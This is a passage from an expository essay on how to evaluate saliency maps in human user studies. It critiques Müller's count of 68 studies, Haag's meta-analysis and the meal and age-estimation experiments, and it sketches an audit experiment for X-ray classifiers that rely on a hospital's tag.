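| Approve or reject a model | Yes | Whether the model has a known fault | Predictions alone, and a sound model | People can tell faulty models from sound ones | General suspicion, visible wrong labels or a hint |
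| Estimate accuracy | On the examples | The measured accuracy | No highlighting | Estimates come closer to the truth | All estimates shift in a lucky direction |
| Make one's own decision with the model's help | Yes | The truth about the image | The prediction alone, and random maps | Maps improve decisions beyond what the prediction does | A second look at the same case |

New papers still rely on designs that people can pass without understanding the model. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) showed 200 people heatmaps of photographs with at least two objects and asked which object the model was focusing on, much as Selvaraju and colleagues had done with cats and dogs ten years earlier. The study excluded anyone who chose the wrong object when the heatmap closely overlapped the right one. This rule favours participants who read a heatmap as an outline.

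*MorphoSHAP* (2026) had participants name an object from a heatmap and a masked photograph, and ensured that no rival method showed a larger part of the picture. This removes one unfair advantage, but a map that just cut out the object would still do well. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) had 65 graduate students rate gradient maps and pick the most comprehensible ones. Neither task had a right or wrong answer.

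### Müller's count of 68 studies

In February 2024, Müller searched four databases for studies of how saliency maps affect human performance. Abstracts almost never mention that a user study measured performance, so the systematic searches found only 14 of the 52 publications she included, while 22 came from following citations.

Müller included studies that showed people real saliency maps for a real deep network's decisions about images and measured performance against some comparison. She excluded text and simulated explanations but did not screen studies for quality. Only 52.9 percent of the 68 studies reported a statistical analysis, even counting those that just stated whether a difference was significant.

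She also excluded theses, which may make the maps look better than they are. She counted the cats and horses study as showing a benefit but left out the two earlier experiments in Alqaraawi's thesis, neither of which found a significant benefit.

Müller separates tasks about the model, such as predicting its output or deciding whether to recommend it, from tasks about the image, such as naming a bird or diagnosing a disease. Tasks were about the model in 54.4 percent of the studies, about the image in 39.7 percent and about both in the rest. She admits that the difference can be slight. Judging whether a picture fragment matches a word counts as a task about the image, while accepting or rejecting a model's label counts as one about the model, although the two tasks have the same structure.

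By her count, 47 studies compared saliency maps with a baseline without explanations. Of these, 55.3 percent reported a benefit, 70.2 percent a null effect and 29.8 percent a negative effect. The percentages add up to more than 100 because one study can report different outcomes for different methods, images or measures.

The 47 studies that reported benefits seem to include some that compared maps only with guessing. Müller's appendix lists benefits for all four HIVE studies in the review, which had no group without maps. She also writes that 38 of the reviewed studies (55.9 percent) had a condition without explanations. Some of the reported benefits are therefore weak evidence of what the maps add.

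The appendix gives outcomes for 49 studies, two more than the text. Maps helped in 21 of 32 studies with tasks about the model and in 5 of 15 with tasks about the image. Of those five, two used maps to teach people visual categories, one tested chess players, one compared maps with randomly chosen regions, and one had doctors grade diabetic eye disease, where the maps also did harm.

Müller also found that maps mostly helped on the model's errors when the task was about the model, but helped only where the model was right when the task was about the image. Her explanation is that people need a warning from the map in the first kind of task and guidance in the second. A shift in bias could produce the same pattern. If maps make people expect more errors, they will do better on the model's wrong outputs and worse on its correct ones, and two of the reviewed studies found this result. In the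 eye disease study, maps raised accuracy when the disease was present and lowered it when it was absent, as would happen if they made doctors more willing to diagnose it. Separating these explanations requires a measure of discrimination, which counts of benefits and harms don't provide.

### Why counting outcomes is not a meta-analysis

Suppose saliency maps help on some task, and ten teams each run a study with an even chance of finding a significant benefit. On average, five will report a benefit and five will report no significant effect. Although the true effect was the same in all ten studies, a reader who counted the results would conclude that it depends on the circumstances.

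A count also gives large and small effects the same weight, so the small gain in the cats and horses study counts as much as Grad-CAM's far larger gain on huskies and wolves. Studies with more conditions also have more chances to record each outcome.

Müller warns against overinterpreting her percentages for much the same reasons. Ordinary saliency maps did worse in 76 percent of the 25 studies that compared them with extended maps or other kinds of explanation, but she cautions that researchers often run such studies to show off a new method.

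A meta-analysis converts each study's result to a common scale and averages the results, giving more weight to the more precise ones. *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2024) did this for 16 studies from 14 papers in which people made either-or decisions. It used the standardised mean difference, which is the difference between two groups' averages measured in standard deviations. The studies were not limited to images or to saliency maps.

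| Comparison | Standardised difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI with explanations vs no help | 0.48 | 0.21 to 0.75 |
| AI with explanations vs AI alone | 0.09 | −0.01 to 0.18 |
| The same, feature attribution only | 0.06 | −0.05 to 0.18 |

People clearly did better with an explained AI than without any help, but nearly all of that benefit came from seeing the AI's prediction. Haag writes at one point that the effect of 0.09 differs from zero. This is a slip, since p = 0.074, and Haag goes on to conclude that explanations had no detectable effect.

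In the cats and horses study, an effect of 0.09 would have been a gain of about 1 percentage point, and the upper limit of 0.18 would have been a gain of only 2 points. Detecting an effect of 0.09 would take about 1,900 people in each group, by the formula used for that study. Most experiments with saliency maps have had fewer than 100.

Haag also rated each study's risk of bias with a standard tool from medical research. Explanations added 0.38 in the studies at high risk, −0.02 in those at intermediate risk and 0.07 in those at low risk. This is a good reason to distrust benefits reported in a review that doesn't filter studies by quality.

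The average effect can be near zero even when effects in particular tasks are large. Haag found no significant difference between types of explanation, but he had too few studies to examine much else. Judging by its references, the meta-analysis also included the cats and horses study, in which people predicted a network's output instead of making their own decisions. If so, the average mixes two kinds of task that Müller thinks should be kept separate.

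### Knowing where, and when it is enough

Müller explains the mixed results across the literature with an idea that Colin and colleagues had proposed for their fox images. In her view, a saliency map helps when a task depends on knowing which part of an image the model uses, but not when people also need to know what information the model uses from that part.

Several results besides those for the huskies and foxes fit this pattern. Maps helped as feedback for people learning to tell apart butterflies, eye diseases or Chinese characters, where a learner needs to know which part to study. In the chess experiment, where location is most of what matters, one kind of map helped experienced players choose a move, while two others led them to choose worse moves by marking too few or too many positions.

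The captions experiment by Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues is the hardest result for this account to explain. The caption was always at the bottom of the picture, so participants only needed to know which region mattered more, but they chose correctly just 52 percent of the time. Shitole and colleagues also asked a question about regions, namely which of two partly blacked-out photographs would score higher, and people with ordinary heatmaps did about as well as guessing. In Shen and Huang's second experiment, maps made participants less accurate on errors caused by the photograph's setting, where location ought to have helped.

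Müller could reply that the maps in these cases were wrong or hard to read. Workers in the captions experiment got the right answer from one attribution method and the wrong one from the other, and Shen and Huang's display showed five maps at once. This defence is fair, but it weakens the account. If a map must also be correct and legible, a task that depends on location only makes it possible for the map to help.

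The results on leaves count against the other half of the account, because Integrated Gradients helped there even though the regions it marked looked about as alike as those on the foxes. Apparently, people can sometimes work out what matters by comparing regions that an automatic measure scores as similar.

Müller's method also limits how much her account can explain. She inferred what each task required from its published description, while knowing the results, and acknowledges that such inferences are prone to error. It would be fairer to have several raters sort the tasks without seeing the results, and then check whether the benefits appear where the raters expected them.

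The review also lacks studies in which people search for a target such as a fracture, where the account predicts the clearest benefit. Müller had to exclude them because they compared people who had both the AI and the map with people who had neither. She points instead to her own experiment with simulated explanations, in which people looked for faults in a visual quality check. They did worse with misplaced highlights than with no highlights, so location evidently mattered in that task.

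*Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) suggests another reason why maps might fail on similar classes. It distinguishes maps that explain why a network predicts a class from contrastive maps, which explain why it predicts that class rather than another. Someone trying to predict when a network will confuse two kinds of fox needs a contrastive map, but most attribution methods explain one class score at a time. A contrastive map might leave out everything the two foxes share and mark only an ear. If such maps helped people with the foxes, the earlier failure would be due to the type of map used, not to a general limit on what marking locations can show.

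### Whether predictions of a model carry over to decisions

Most people who use a classifier make their own decisions with its output in front of them, and never have to predict that output. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether prediction experiments are a good guide to such decisions.

They used 24 photographs of meals and a simulated AI that made mistakes on a quarter of them. The question was whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients on the plate. The explanations showed either four meals that the AI had rated as similar or a list of the ingredients it had recognised, rather than saliency maps.

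In the prediction experiment, 183 people saw the true fat content and an explanation, and predicted the AI's answer. In the decision experiment, 102 other people answered the question about fat themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's recommendation with each kind of explanation in turn, 19 saw the recommendation alone and 18 had no help.

| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI: correct answers | 64% | 64% |
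| Predicting the AI: trust (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Deciding: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Deciding: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Deciding: trust (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |

Trust and preference both reversed between the experiments. Of the participants making predictions, 62 percent preferred the AI that showed similar meals. Of those making decisions, 63 percent preferred the AI that listed ingredients, even though they caught fewer of the AI's errors with that explanation. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

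The evidence about performance is weaker. Neither experiment found an overall difference in accuracy between the two explanations. Only the 15-point gap on wrong recommendations could not have been anticipated from the prediction task. That gap arose partly because participants were more willing to follow the AI when it listed ingredients, but they were also better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones when it showed similar meals ($d'$ of about 1.10 compared with 0.83).

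The prediction task may also have been too confusing to show a difference between explanations. Participants knew the true fat content, so they could have scored about 75 percent by always predicting that the model would be correct, but they scored 11 points lower than that.

Buçinca and colleagues think the tasks give different results because people have to study an AI's explanations to predict its output but can skip them when making a decision. This is consistent with a small additional study in which eleven people made the decisions while thinking aloud, which presumably made them pay more attention. Eight of them preferred the similar meals, like the participants in the prediction experiment.

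Müller replies that some people do need to predict what a model will do, including developers and those who evaluate the safety of computer vision systems. I think this is right, and Buçinca and colleagues' explanation supports it. An auditor's job is to find out how a model will behave, so auditors have the same reason to study the explanations as participants in a prediction experiment do. The results on meals are a good argument against using prediction tasks to show that explanations improve diagnoses, but they give little reason to avoid using these tasks to show that explanations help auditors.

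### Real, faulty and random maps in age estimation

*Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (Chu, Roy and Andreas, 2020) tested how actual saliency maps affect a decision. In the study, 1,058 online workers guessed people's ages from photographs of faces. Depending on their group, they also saw a network's prediction and one of three maps. The real map came from Integrated Gradients and mostly marked the eyes and the lines on the face. The faulty map came from another network, trained on photographs whose background brightness varied with age. The random map marked spots near the edge of the picture.

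| Shown with the photograph | Average error in years | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.0 | 9.4 to 10.5 |
| Prediction | 8.4 | 7.8 to 9.0 |
| Prediction and real map | 8.0 | 7.5 to 8.5 |
| Prediction and faulty map | 8.5 | 8.0 to 9.1 |
| Prediction and random map | 8.7 | 8.1 to 9.2 |

Seeing the network's prediction helped the workers, but none of the maps made a significant difference beyond it. The network alone was off by 8.5 years. The workers' error fell to 8.0 years when the network was introduced as a fallible teammate called Pat, with a picture of a robot, as it did when they saw the real map. Workers also rated how reasonable and easy to understand the maps were. The random maps scored 4.71 out of 7, not far below the real maps' 5.37.

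Chu and colleagues conclude that the quality of the explanations was unimportant, but their data don't establish this. The three maps ranked in the expected order, and judging by the intervals, the gap of 0.7 years between real and random maps has a margin of about 0.7 years either way, so the advantage of real maps could be more than a year or nothing. The researchers calculated that they would very probably detect a difference of one year, but they appear to have counted each worker's ten guesses as independent, which overstates the study's statistical power.

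Faulty and random maps did not significantly lower people's trust either, measured by how close their guesses were to the prediction. But every worker who saw a prediction saw one from the same good network, whatever the map, so ignoring a bad map was the right thing to do. One worker noticed that the maps missed the face but used the predictions anyway because "the ages sound mostly correct". Testing whether a bad map helps people reject a bad model would have required showing the faulty network's maps with its own predictions.

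Attaching bad maps to good predictions is useful for isolating a map's effect on a decision. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) reports that in medical imaging, explanations improved people's performance when the explanation and the AI were both right or both wrong, and harmed it when only one was right, for instance when the AI was right but its explanation contained many inaccuracies.

Other medical studies differ on whether explanations improve diagnosis. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a literature review, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons whose accuracy was 82.5 percent alone, 87.7 percent with an AI's prediction and 88.5 percent when SmoothGrad maps were added. When the explanations led the surgeons to change a decision, the change was wrong 31 percent of the time. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists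 averaged 79.9 percent with predictions alone and 82.7 percent with explanations too (p = 0.013). With the explanations, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. Going by Haag's results, an average gain of 2.8 points is well within the range to expect from a single study.

*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports a larger gain. Three radiologists assessed 912 scans first without Grad-CAM heatmaps and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7 to 99.9 percent, and their reading time fell by about a quarter. But they had already seen the scans once when they used the heatmaps, and no one read the scans twice without heatmaps for comparison.

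### From a claim to a design

Suppose a company claims that Grad-CAM heatmaps help auditors reject X-ray classifiers that rely on a hospital's tag in the corner of the image. A research team could test this claim with the following experiment.

1. Write down the decision. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) recommends specifying the state of the world that matters, the information people receive, the actions open to them and the value of each result. Here the state is whether the classifier relies on the tag. The auditor sees X-rays, outputs and perhaps heatmaps, and then approves or rejects the classifier. Approving a faulty one presumably costs more than rejecting a sound one. Guessing labels from heatmaps or estimating accuracy would test some other claim.

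2. Establish the correct answers by intervention. The team trains several classifiers, pastes the tag onto X-rays that lack it and counts how often each classifier's output changes. It keeps those that clearly rely on the tag and those that clearly don't.

3. Find out how much the heatmaps could help. A pilot without them shows how many faulty classifiers auditors already reject. A simple program can then test whether the amount of attribution on the tag separates the faulty classifiers from the sound ones. When *Explanations are a Means to an End* reanalysed an earlier experiment on the sentiment of texts, the explanations turned out to add very little to what participants already knew, so the lack of improvement was no surprise. If the heatmaps mark the tag just as strongly for sound classifiers, the team should fix the maps before recruiting anyone.

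4. Choose the comparison groups. One group sees no maps, another sees maps of eye-catching regions and a third sees Grad-CAM. All of them get the same X-rays and the same time, the tag is as rare as in the hospital's own records, and nobody mentions it. Each auditor judges two classifiers for different parts of the body, only one of which is faulty, so that finding the tag in one doesn't give away the answer for the other.

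5. Decide on the score and the number of people. Suppose auditors without maps reject 40 percent of the faulty classifiers and 20 percent of the sound ones, and the company expects heatmaps to raise the first figure to 60 percent and leave the second alone. For 80 percent power, detecting that rise takes about 95 auditors per group. Showing that it is larger than any rise for the sound classifiers takes about 157, because the calculation then involves four uncertain percentages instead of two. Without this second comparison, heatmaps that only made auditors more suspicious would pass the test.

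6. Match the participants to the claim. Three groups of 157 make 471 auditors, and only 5.9 percent of the studies in Müller's review used AI experts at all. The team could recruit students instead, but the result would then be about students. It could also have each auditor judge more classifiers with different faults, which needs fewer people but tests a broader claim than the one about the tag.

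If the company also wants to claim that the same heatmaps help radiologists diagnose patients, it needs a different experiment, in which radiologists make the diagnoses and the control group sees the classifier's prediction without a map.
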